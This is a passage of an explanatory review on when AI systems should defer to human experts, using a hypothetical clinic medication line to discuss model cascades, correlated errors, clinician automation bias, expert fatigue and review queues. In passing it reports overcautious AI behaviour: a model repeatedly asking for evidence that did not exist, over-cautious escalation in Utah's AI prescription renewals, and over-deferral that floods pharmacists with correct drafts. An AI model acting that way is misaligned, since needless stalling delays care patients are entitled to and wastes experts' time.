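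An AI agent that carries out a task in many steps can defer individual steps to a larger model. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated household chores and on a grid where the agent must find a key and unlock a door. A small model proposes each action, and the system measures how improbable the action's tokens were on average. If this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a large model chooses the action from scratch.

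On the chores, the large model took over about 15% of the steps. Qwen3-80B with help from GPT-5.2 completed 80.8% of 400 tasks, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone, a difference well within the margin of error. The combination cost about $16 and GPT-5.2 alone about $45. On the grid, deferral raised the success rate from 85.5% to 95.0%, still short of the 99.0% that GPT-5.2 reached alone. Handing over random steps achieved 93.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the larger model and little from using the uncertainty signal to choose the steps.

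The signal also tended to come late. On the chores, the small model grew more uncertain the longer it followed a wrong approach, and many handovers came near the end of failing attempts. In a long exchange with a patient, a late handover might reach the pharmacist after the patient had acted on an earlier reply.

Results on medical examination questions were less encouraging. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built a chain from a Llama model with one billion parameters to one with eight billion, and then to a human expert. They measured how much accuracy improved per extra unit of computing cost, relative to replacing the small model with the larger one. With their most effective signal, the two-model cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of cost on easy school science questions and 38% more on harder ones. The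 figure was 5.6% (standard error 9.7) on US medical board questions and −3.7% (standard error 9.2) on Indian medical entrance questions, so neither medical result is distinguishable from no gain.

Tang and Chen cite this work as evidence that cascading on the same signal helps little. The work does not rule out medical cascades in general, because its models were tiny by current standards and their confidence signals were poor on these questions. Chuang and colleagues used a specially trained confidence token to match a larger model's performance on medical questions while sending it only 40% of them. The medication line would need either a confidence signal that works on its own questions or a second model with clearly different strengths. A larger version of the same model may offer neither.

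Chang, Kwon and colleagues argue in *CascadeDebate* that cascades have a different fault: a single model at each stage passes ambiguous questions up too early. They instead have a group of models deliberate on an uncertain question before the system sends it to a more expensive model or a person. The group can still settle on a wrong answer if its members make the same mistake.

### Errors that models share

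A second opinion is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a second model checks all 1,000 of the medication line's drafts and is also wrong on 5% of questions. If the two models' errors were independent, the second would repeat only 2.5 of the first's 50 errors, and the error rate among drafts on which they agreed would be 0.3%. If it repeated half of the 50, 25 wrong drafts would pass the check, and the error rate among agreed drafts would be 2.6%. The models would agree on more drafts in the second case, 950 instead of 905, and the clinic might mistake this for better accuracy.

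*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Using models from different developers does not always prevent this. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

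Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculates how far shared errors limit any combination of models. Let β be the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. A router, vote or cascade that must return one of the models' answers cannot be right on those questions, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so β, the share of problems that every model fails, was 5.2%, and no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted a β of only 2.1%. Relying on pairwise failure rates can therefore make a large pool look safer than it is.

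Routers often fall well short of perfect model choice. On a mixture of easier tests, a perfect choice among 15 models would have been right on 96.7% of questions, compared with 92.3% for the best single model. Chen tried four routers, and none reliably beat that model. One of them, GPT-5-mini with a short description of each model's strengths, sent every question to it. When the strongest models disagreed, it was hard to tell from the question which would be right. *L2D-Clinical* had an easier problem because its two models failed in different and recognisable ways.

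The ceiling applies only to systems that choose among the models' answers. A pharmacist, a drug database or a new fact from the patient can lead to an answer that no model in the pool gave.

### Asking for more evidence

Asking the user takes little effort, but current models differ widely in when they do it. In Yang and Wu's comparison of deciding, asking and deferring, Qwen 3.8 27B asked in 80% of cases when it had seen a quarter of the evidence. It still asked in 50% of cases when it had seen all the evidence and had nothing left to request. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases with three quarters of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra, run with reasoning switched off, deferred more often than Gemini. Even with all the evidence, at least two of the models chose different actions in 37 of 50 cases.

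Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions, by comparing the item it requested with one drawn at random from the same patient's hidden evidence. Across 105 comparisons, Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after seeing the item it requested and 57% of the time after seeing the random one, a difference that may be due to chance. Its diagnoses were no more accurate after the requested item, with 65% correct compared with 67% after the random one.

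In another comparison, Qwen received the same 200 sets of evidence but could only diagnose or abstain. The counts below are calculated from Yang and Wu's percentages.

| Options | Diagnoses given | Right | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 137 | 105 | 32 | 23% |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 108 | 78 | 30 | 28% |

With more options, Qwen gave 27 fewer right diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. In the cases where it had all the evidence, it made seven fewer errors, but it gave no diagnosis in half of those cases because it asked for facts that did not exist. The cases had no reference label for the best action, so the experiment cannot show which model chose best. It suggests that the medication line should ask a fixed set of questions rather than let the model decide what to ask and when.

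Sometimes more evidence will arrive without the model asking for it. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) trains a model to follow a conversation between a patient and an ambulance crew or doctor. After every two utterances, the model either names a diagnosis or waits. Ge and colleagues call waiting "defer", though the model doesn't hand the case to anyone else.

Transcripts do not record the moment at which a diagnosis became justified, so the researchers estimated it. They took the earliest point after the opening exchanges from which a model was right in at least six of eight attempts, there and at every later point. They trained a small model to wait until that point, then refined it with rewards for being early, being right the first time and staying right. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never giving one. If q is the chance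 of being right, this reward alone favours a diagnosis over permanent silence when

q − 4.5(1 − q) > −1.5

or when q is above about 55%. That may suit an assistant whose suggestions a crew can ignore, but it is far too low for replies that go straight to patients.

The table compares the trained model with two much larger ones, which ran without extended reasoning. A model made a "sound choice" if it waited when its best guess was wrong or named a diagnosis when its best guess was right.

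| Model | Ambulance simulations: first diagnosis right | Ambulance simulations: sound choices | Doctor–patient interviews: first diagnosis right | Doctor–patient interviews: sound choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 76.7% | 79.3% | 51.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 75.8% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, but the small model was slightly better at deciding when to commit. On the interviews, all three chose badly about four times in ten. The test sets were small, with 60 simulations and 69 interviews.

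People also find this decision hard. A clinician who read the 60 simulations in the same way got 68.3% of first diagnoses right, compared with 75.0% for DoC in the same run. On the complete conversations, the clinician got 90% right and DoC got 80%. The clinician then reviewed DoC's predictions knowing the correct diagnoses, and rated them helpful in 35 simulations and harmful in 20. Wrong diagnoses were the most common reason for not rating them helpful, cited in 11 of 25 cases. The other reasons were poor timing, never naming a diagnosis and changes after the first diagnosis.

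### Safe defaults

In an emergency, the medication line should respond immediately instead of placing the message in the pharmacist's queue. If a patient writes that her tongue is swelling after taking a new blood-pressure tablet, she needs an ambulance whether the cause is an allergy or a known side effect of the drug. The system should check for signs of an emergency before it drafts a reply, because a high-confidence draft would otherwise bypass the check.

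The cut-off for this instruction can be very low. If, hypothetically, a needless ambulance call costs $1,000 and a missed emergency costs $1,000,000, the instruction is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above 0.1%. It still has to be limited to messages with specific warning signs. If the system gave it whenever confidence was low, it would send 100 patients a day to the emergency services, most of them with ordinary questions.

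A milder default such as "Do not take another dose until the pharmacist replies" is sensible for ibuprofen but could be dangerous for a drug that prevents seizures. Saying nothing is not safe either, as Wu and colleagues showed in their study of medical advice. The clinic would need pharmacists to write a default for each class of drug in advance.

### Two deployed designs

CataractBot, a chatbot that Microsoft Research India developed for cataract-surgery patients, replies at once from a curated knowledge base, and doctors verify the answers afterwards, according to its makers. It does not rely on a confidence signal to choose which answers a person should see. The weakness is that a patient may act on a wrong answer before a doctor corrects it. On the medication line, this design would suit questions about preparing for an appointment better than questions about whether to take a tablet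 now.

OpenAI chose to send sensitive ChatGPT conversations to another model, a plan it announced on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. In a passage that Reece (2025) quotes, the company gives signs of "acute distress" as an example of what would trigger a switch to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that testing had begun. In his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, he explains that the system switches models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. The Decoder noted that users would not otherwise notice the switch, and that the trigger had widened from acute distress to any sensitive or emotional topic.

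A reasoning model can spend more time on a difficult message, but it cannot telephone a relative or examine anyone, and it may share blind spots with the model it replaces. OpenAI also changed the default model so that less depended on switching models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. This reduction applies to the updated default model, so it does not show how well the router detects distress. OpenAI also trained the updated model to guide people towards professional care, which leaves the user to seek that care. All these accounts predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models and do not establish how ChatGPT routes such conversations today.

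## Do people decide well when a case is handed to them?

So far, the clinic's calculations have used a 4% error rate for its pharmacists, whether or not a machine has seen the question first. Most research on deferral makes a similar assumption. Researchers often estimate a combined system's accuracy from answers that people gave when no machine was involved. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) question this practice in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. If people decide differently when they know a machine has passed them a case, the cost rule is using the wrong error rate for the expert.

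### A test with 259 clinicians

Researchers tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in US hospitals. About three quarters were physicians, and nearly all the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each worked through nine online cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of these, or none of them. The clinicians judged how likely each cause was and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the correct diagnoses.

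The first three cases came without AI scores. In the other six, a classifier trained on chest X-rays and health records gave each of the three conditions a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant the condition was probably present. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that sometimes withheld a score and showed a notice that it was deferring. The second version withheld at least one score in three of the six cases.

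The researchers, not the classifier, chose which predictions to withhold. They hid 28 of its 135 predictions from the second group, picking ones on which its accuracy averaged 10%. Any other scores for the same patient stayed visible. Because the researchers used the correct answers to choose, they could study how clinicians respond to deferral without also testing a confidence signal. Clinicians in the second group had to pass a quiz question checking that they understood a withheld score was no evidence for or against the condition.

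The table gives the results for the conditions with bad predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Notice of deferral | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Unneeded treatments are given as a share of the decisions where the patient did not need treatment, and missed treatments as a share of those where the patient did. Deferral recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong predictions. It brought unneeded treatments back to about their original level, but clinicians missed as many treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. The remaining gap in overall accuracy (55% against 62%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was.

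Diagnostic accuracy recovered better, falling from 63% without AI to 53% with the wrong predictions but reaching 62% with deferral. When the classifier was right, both groups saw its predictions, and treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in one group and 83% in the other.

The increase in missed treatments matters because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in language models' medical advice were omissions, and a clinic defers cases partly so that a person can notice what the model left out.

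The researchers offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had passed the quiz. Or the visible scores may have brought the other conditions to mind more easily, an effect called availability bias. Either could happen on the medication line. If a patient asked about three medicines and the system drafted advice on two but deferred the third, the pharmacist might give the third too little thought. Deferring the whole question would avoid this, though the experiment did not test that design.

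The experiment used written cases, with no real patient at risk, and a classifier that produced scores instead of fluent text. Clinicians might react differently to a language model. They always saw the cases without AI first, so the order may explain part of the difference from the baseline. Only the comparison between the two AI versions was randomised.

Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, but by 2 points among the 78 who had. However, this analysis was exploratory, and those who had used one were also older and more likely to be physicians.

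### What should the expert see?

Bondi and colleagues found that telling people an AI system has deferred can improve their decisions. Their participants judged whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had deferred all 80 photographs, but the participants did not know that it had deferred every one. Each photograph came with no information about the AI, a notice that it had deferred, its prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. The researchers balanced the set so that the AI's predictions were correct for half of the photographs.

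Participants did significantly better when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that sharing a prediction can do harm when the image is ambiguous. They also cite research showing that people can give a task more attention when it is more demanding, which might explain why telling participants about the deferral helped.

The two experiments differ in how much of the AI's output people could still see after a deferral. Each photograph came with a single yes-or-no question, so withholding the prediction removed the AI's whole answer. The clinicians had three related conditions to consider and could still see scores for some of them. This difference fits the availability explanation, but the tasks and participants differed in too many other ways to tell whether that explanation is right.

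The medication line is closer to the photograph task if it defers whole questions. The pharmacist could then read the patient's message with a note that the system was unsure, and write an answer before seeing the draft. Hiding the draft permanently would waste some useful advice, because three quarters of the drafts in the low band are correct, compared with half of the predictions in the photograph task.

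The mix of deferred cases can also affect people's accuracy. A system that has seen few examples of a condition is often unsure about it, so it defers more of those cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which only 3.2% showed a collapsed lung, the rarer class. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

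To test how an unbalanced set affects people's accuracy, the researchers asked 226 participants to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Smooth galaxies made up 50% of the images for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. Participants did worse on whichever type was more common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced set, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were.

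This is the reverse of the problem in airport screening and mammography, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided sets, participants who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. If nine in ten deferred ibuprofen questions should get the answer "avoid it", a pharmacist might likewise start looking for an exception. A pharmacist knows far more about drugs than the participants knew about galaxies, so the effect could be much smaller. The clinic could still warn its staff that most deferred questions may have the same answer, which Pesenti and colleagues suggest but did not test.

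### Automation bias

If the pharmacist sees the model's draft, they may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes a mammography study. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

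*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

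The doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted gap on those cases would be about 28 points.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so its results can't show how much of the harm came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice. A doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation and reasoned alone might still have scored lower than a doctor who received a correct one. The mammography study has the same limitation, although a fall to 19.8% is too large to explain easily by the lack of good advice.

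Doctors may copy less in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps with referrals to specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which notes came from doctors who had PreA's help, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but because the notes were compared as a whole, doctors could still have followed the chatbot in the few cases where it was wrong.

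### Hiding doubtful outputs

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied suppression, in which an auditing process estimates which predictions are unreliable and withholds them from clinicians. They used large hospital datasets to simulate clinicians and a machine-learning system predicting deaths, intensive-care admissions and readmissions. When the system was better than the clinicians, suppression improved their combined performance without making the predictions less fair to particular groups of patients. Adding estimates of the system's uncertainty improved the results further. When the clinicians were better, their judgment alone was often at least as fair as the combination.

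A simulation cannot show whether a real clinician would take a missing prediction as reassurance. The respiratory-failure experiment suggests some would, even when the system withholds exactly the predictions it should. A hospital would therefore need to test withholding predictions with its own staff and count missed treatments separately from unnecessary ones.

Withholding some advice may also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI advised one group on every decision but sometimes abstained with the other group, who knew that it advised selectively. The researchers chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so better advice could not explain any difference between the groups.

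Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes abstained, while other participants tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the self-described experts' greater acceptance to reduced mental effort, since confident people have to weigh each recommendation against their own view. When the AI always advised, these participants accepted less of its advice over time, even though the advice was always sound.

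Pharmacists might likewise take drafts more seriously if the system showed them fewer poor ones. But accepting more advice was an improvement in this experiment only because none of the advice was bad. On the medication line, taking drafts more seriously could increase automation bias. The experiment's "experts" also rated their own knowledge highly but may not have had professional training.

### Sending reasons or a warning with the case

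Withholding the model's output leaves the expert alone with the hardest cases. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, propose guided deferral, which gives the expert the model's best reason for a diagnosis and its best reason against. They tested it on written reports of spinal MRI scans, using a language model to detect whether each report described a narrowing at a particular place in the spine. With p as the estimated probability of a narrowing, the system's confidence is

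c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

A probability of 0.95 gives a confidence of 0.9, and so does 0.05, which indicates just as strongly that the narrowing is absent. A probability of 0.6 gives a confidence of only 0.2. The system sends the cases with the lowest confidence to a person, along with the two reasons.

In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders handled the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. They first answered each case without guidance. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its reasons and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than either they or the model did alone. They were more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

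The gain is encouraging but hard to interpret. The study had no group that was told only that the model disagreed and then reconsidered, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Participants also saw no guidance when they agreed with the model, so they had no chance to correct errors that both they and the model had made. Specialists might gain less because they make fewer mistakes to begin with.

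Reasons can also lead specialists to abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers of CORA, a language model that cites medical sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

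The cited sources made a large difference when CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Apparent support also helped physicians correct their own mistakes. They adopted a right answer from CORA 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time otherwise. The samples for wrong advice are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder, but writing down an answer first did not protect these physicians from being misled.

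A draft that cites only supporting sources could therefore be riskier for the medication line than one that gives reasons on both sides. Neither study compared the two formats directly, but the clinic could do so by giving pharmacists a mix of right and wrong drafts in each format and counting how often they abandoned a correct answer.

A warning about the draft's reliability may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored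 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial combined the general accuracy figure with the case-by-case ratings, so it does not show which helped. Deliberate errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. Different models often make the same mistake, and the pharmacist could then see a green light on a wrong draft.

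### When the expert's errors cancel the benefit

Rearranging the cost rule gives the highest expert error rate at which deferral still saves money. For the clinic's middle band, where each error costs $1,000, that limit is 0.09 − 15/1,000 = 7.5%. The next table applies this limit to the band's 200 daily questions. Sending the drafts would cost $18,000 a day in errors.

| Pharmacists' error rate | Wrong replies | Daily cost of deferring | Daily saving |
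|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | $11,000 | $7,000 |
| 7.5% | 15 | $18,000 | $0 |
| 10% | 20 | $23,000 | −$5,000 |

In the low band, where a quarter of the drafts are wrong, deferring to the pharmacists is worthwhile as long as they err on fewer than 23.5% of questions. A modest change in their accuracy could therefore reverse the decision about the middle band, but the low band would still be well worth deferring.

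Missed treatments rose by about a third in the respiratory-failure experiment. If a notice of deferral raised the pharmacists' error rate by the same proportion, from 4% to 5.4%, deferring the middle band would still save money, but the saving would fall to about $4,200 a day. This estimate assumes the pharmacists would make errors on 4% of deferred questions without the notice, but those questions may be harder than the ones they usually answer. The clinic should therefore measure their errors on deferred questions, presented exactly as they will be in use.

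A second pharmacist could check a random sample of these replies without knowing who or what wrote them. Four errors in 100 replies would not justify deferring the middle band, because the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 9%, which is over the limit. Twelve errors in 300 would lower the bound to about 6.4%, which is under the limit.

An expert's error rate can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine people who labeled images for a dataset and whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although all nine had passed the dataset's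 attention checks.

Ordinary learning to defer uses one estimate of the expert's accuracy for a given kind of case. Mou and colleagues let the estimate depend on time as well. Without a review fee, the system should defer case x at time t when

Pr(expert is right on x at time t) ≥ Pr(model's best answer to x is right)

They tried two ways of learning this rule. The simpler one trains a separate deferral score for each position in the expert's sequence of cases, so the fiftieth case of the day can have a different score from the fifth. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. Given the new case and whether the expert was right at the last check, it estimates whether to defer.

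Both versions were consistently more accurate than ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, though some of their changes in accuracy followed records of real people. The method can therefore track fatigue in a simulated expert, but the tests did not examine how a tired radiologist would respond to a system that sent fewer cases as the day went on.

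Suppose the medication line's pharmacists err on 4% of middle-band questions in the morning and 10% in the afternoon, with 100 questions in each half of the day. Their average error rate is 7%, just under the limit, so a fixed rule would defer all 200 questions at a cost of $17,000. Deferring only the morning's questions and sending the afternoon's drafts straight to patients would cost $14,500, of which $5,500 is for the morning's questions and $9,000 is for errors in the afternoon's drafts.

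The clinic would rarely know at once whether a pharmacist's last reply was right, so it would struggle to give the recurrent network the feedback it uses. A timetable based on past checks would be easier to run. Holding the afternoon's non-urgent questions until the next morning might also be a better remedy for fatigue than sending patients more doubtful drafts. If the clinic could do this and the pharmacists still erred on only 4% of the held questions, the 200 questions would cost $11,000, though some patients would have to wait overnight.

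## What does deferral cost when experts are scarce?

The cost rule charges the clinic $15 for every review, whether its pharmacists are idle or have a week's questions waiting. That price covers only the pharmacists' time. Patients bear most of the other burdens of deferral, so a clinic that considers only its own spending will tend to defer too much.

| Cost | Who bears it | Example on the medication line |
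|---|---|---|
| Experts' time | The clinic | A pharmacist spends ten minutes on each deferred question |
| Waiting | The patient | The reply comes tomorrow instead of within seconds |
| Care not given | The patient | She skips a tablet she needs until someone confirms the dose |
| Giving up | The patient, and whoever treats her later | She stops waiting for a reply and guesses |
| Displaced work | Other patients | A pharmacist rewrites a correct draft while an urgent question waits |

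Unnecessary reviews can keep pharmacists from other work for most of the day. If an error costs $1,000, the cost rule defers the low and middle bands, which together hold 300 drafts. Only 43 of these are wrong, so the pharmacists spend about six sevenths of their time on questions the model answered correctly. Some over-deferral is unavoidable because the signal cannot identify which 43 drafts are wrong, but over-deferral matters much more when the pharmacists have no time to spare. Over-cautious escalation was also a problem when Utah let an AI renew prescriptions.

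### A queue that keeps growing

A pharmacist can read a draft in three minutes, but a deferred question takes about ten, because the pharmacist has to look into it and write a reply. The 300 daily deferrals need 50 hours of work. Five pharmacists working eight hours each have 40 hours, enough for 240 questions, so the backlog grows by 60 a day. After 20 working days, 1,200 questions are waiting, and a patient who writes in at that point will wait five working days for an answer.

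The backlog could also stop growing because patients give up. If 60 of the 300 patients left each day without an answer, the pharmacists would keep pace with the rest and the queue would look stable. The clinic should therefore count the patients who leave this way as well as those still waiting.

If the clinic cannot hire more pharmacists, it has to release some drafts it would rather defer. The best ones to release are in the middle band, where deferring saves $35 per question, compared with $195 in the low band. Releasing 60 middle-band drafts a day would add three errors on average and raise the daily cost from $23,500 to $25,600. The clinic could afford the missing ten hours, since the $35 saving already accounts for the pharmacists' pay, but in many places there are no pharmacists to hire.

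Cutting deferrals to exactly 240 a day would still leave patients waiting, because questions arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest textbook queue, with one expert and random arrivals, the average number of cases waiting or under review is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the expert is busy. That gives four cases when the expert is busy 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A clinic that wants short waits has to leave some of its experts' time unused.

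### Putting a price on the queue

A fixed threshold defers the same kinds of question however long the queue is. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how the threshold should change as cases build up. In their model, time passes in rounds, with at most one question arriving in each. The cost of a round is

cost = c_hold × B + c_exp × A + c_e × (1 − A) × (1 − Y)

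B is the number of cases already in the queue, and c_hold is the cost of keeping one case there for a round. A equals 1 if the system defers the new question and 0 if it sends the model's answer. Y equals 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Deferring costs c_exp, and sending a wrong answer costs c_e.

The cost rule still applies, but the price of deferring now depends on the queue. If h is the chance that the model's answer is right and M(b) is the cost of adding a case when b are already waiting, the system defers when

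h < 1 − M(b)/c_e

M(b) includes the review and the extra waiting that the new case will cause. Saketos and colleagues prove that M(b) never falls as the queue gets longer. An expert with an empty queue can start a new case at once and may finish before another arrives, but when the queue is long, the new case has to wait and also delays later cases. The accuracy threshold below which the system defers therefore falls as the queue grows, so the system releases some answers that it would have sent to an expert if the queue were shorter.

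The waiting cost has a simple formula if no new cases arrive and the experts finish one case in each round with probability μ. Each case then takes 1/μ rounds on average. All b cases are in the queue while the experts deal with the first, b − 1 remain during the second, and so on. The total cost of clearing the queue is

D(b) = c_hold × b(b + 1)/(2μ)

and one more case adds c_hold × (b + 1)/μ.

On the medication line, a round is one minute. Five pharmacists who each take ten minutes per question together finish one every two minutes, so μ is 0.5. Suppose the clinic prices waiting at $3 per question for each working hour, or five cents a minute. The last column of the table adds this waiting cost to the $15 review cost and allows for the pharmacists' 4% error rate.

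| Questions waiting | Cost of clearing the queue | Waiting cost added by one more | Accuracy below which to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0.10 | 94.5% |
| 60 | $183 | $6.10 | 93.9% |
| 300 | $4,515 | $30.10 | 91.5% |
| 1,000 | $50,050 | $100.10 | 84.5% |

The model answers 91% of middle-band questions correctly, so the clinic should stop deferring them before the queue reaches about 350 questions. The limit is below 350 because each deferred question also delays those that arrive later. If the queue grows by 60 questions a day, it would reach 350 on the sixth day. The low band, where the model is right 75% of the time, would still be worth deferring with 1,000 questions in the queue.

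The thresholds in the researchers' own tests fall much faster. They set the penalty for an error at 1, for a review at 0.25 and for holding a case at 0.03 per round, and gave the experts a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. For the last question in a run, these figures imply that with an empty queue the system should defer any answer with less than a 69% chance of being right. With four cases waiting the cut-off is 35%, and with seven it is 9%. The queue holds at most eight cases, and when it is full the system must send the model's answer, however doubtful. A clinic would need a safe default for that situation, or a second set of experts.

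### Learning the error rates on the job

The threshold is useful only if the clinic knows how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues propose KL-PBD, an algorithm that estimates these rates from the experts' reviews. It starts with an accuracy estimate of zero, so it defers heavily at first. As reviews come back, it calculates a cautious lower bound on the model's accuracy at each confidence level and applies the queue threshold to that bound.

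When there are few reviews, the lower bound is far below the observed accuracy. In a run of 100,000 questions, nine right answers out of ten give a bound of about 15%, so the system keeps deferring at that level. With 900 right out of 1,000, the bound rises to about 84%.

This caution guards against selective feedback. Experts check only the answers the system defers, so its data omits the errors it releases. Suppose the medication line starts with no data and sends its first ten middle-band drafts to the pharmacists. There is a 39% chance that all ten are correct (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39). A system that used the plain average would then estimate the model's accuracy in this band at 100% and stop deferring these drafts. It would release 18 wrong drafts a day and never receive the reviews that could correct its estimate.

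Saketos and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that used plain averages in this way. With one small model on a set of competition mathematics problems, it deferred 15% to 31% of the questions, depending on the run. Its regret, the loss it incurred beyond that of a policy that knows the true accuracies, ranged from 11 to 10,658. Regret tended to be highest in the runs with the least deferral, because the algorithm had stopped collecting the evidence it needed.

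The main tests used questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams). The model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed was the confidence signal. The table shows the average regret for Qwen3-4B over 100,000 questions, in units of one wrong answer.

| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
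| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, with a less cautious bound | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Same rule with plain averages | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Same rule, treating agreement as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| KL-UCB-4P, which ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Ignoring the queue did the most damage when the model deferred often. On GSM8K the model was right about 95% of the time, so it rarely deferred and the queue stayed short. In another test on MedMCQA, the experts could finish a case every round, and ignoring the queue made no difference.

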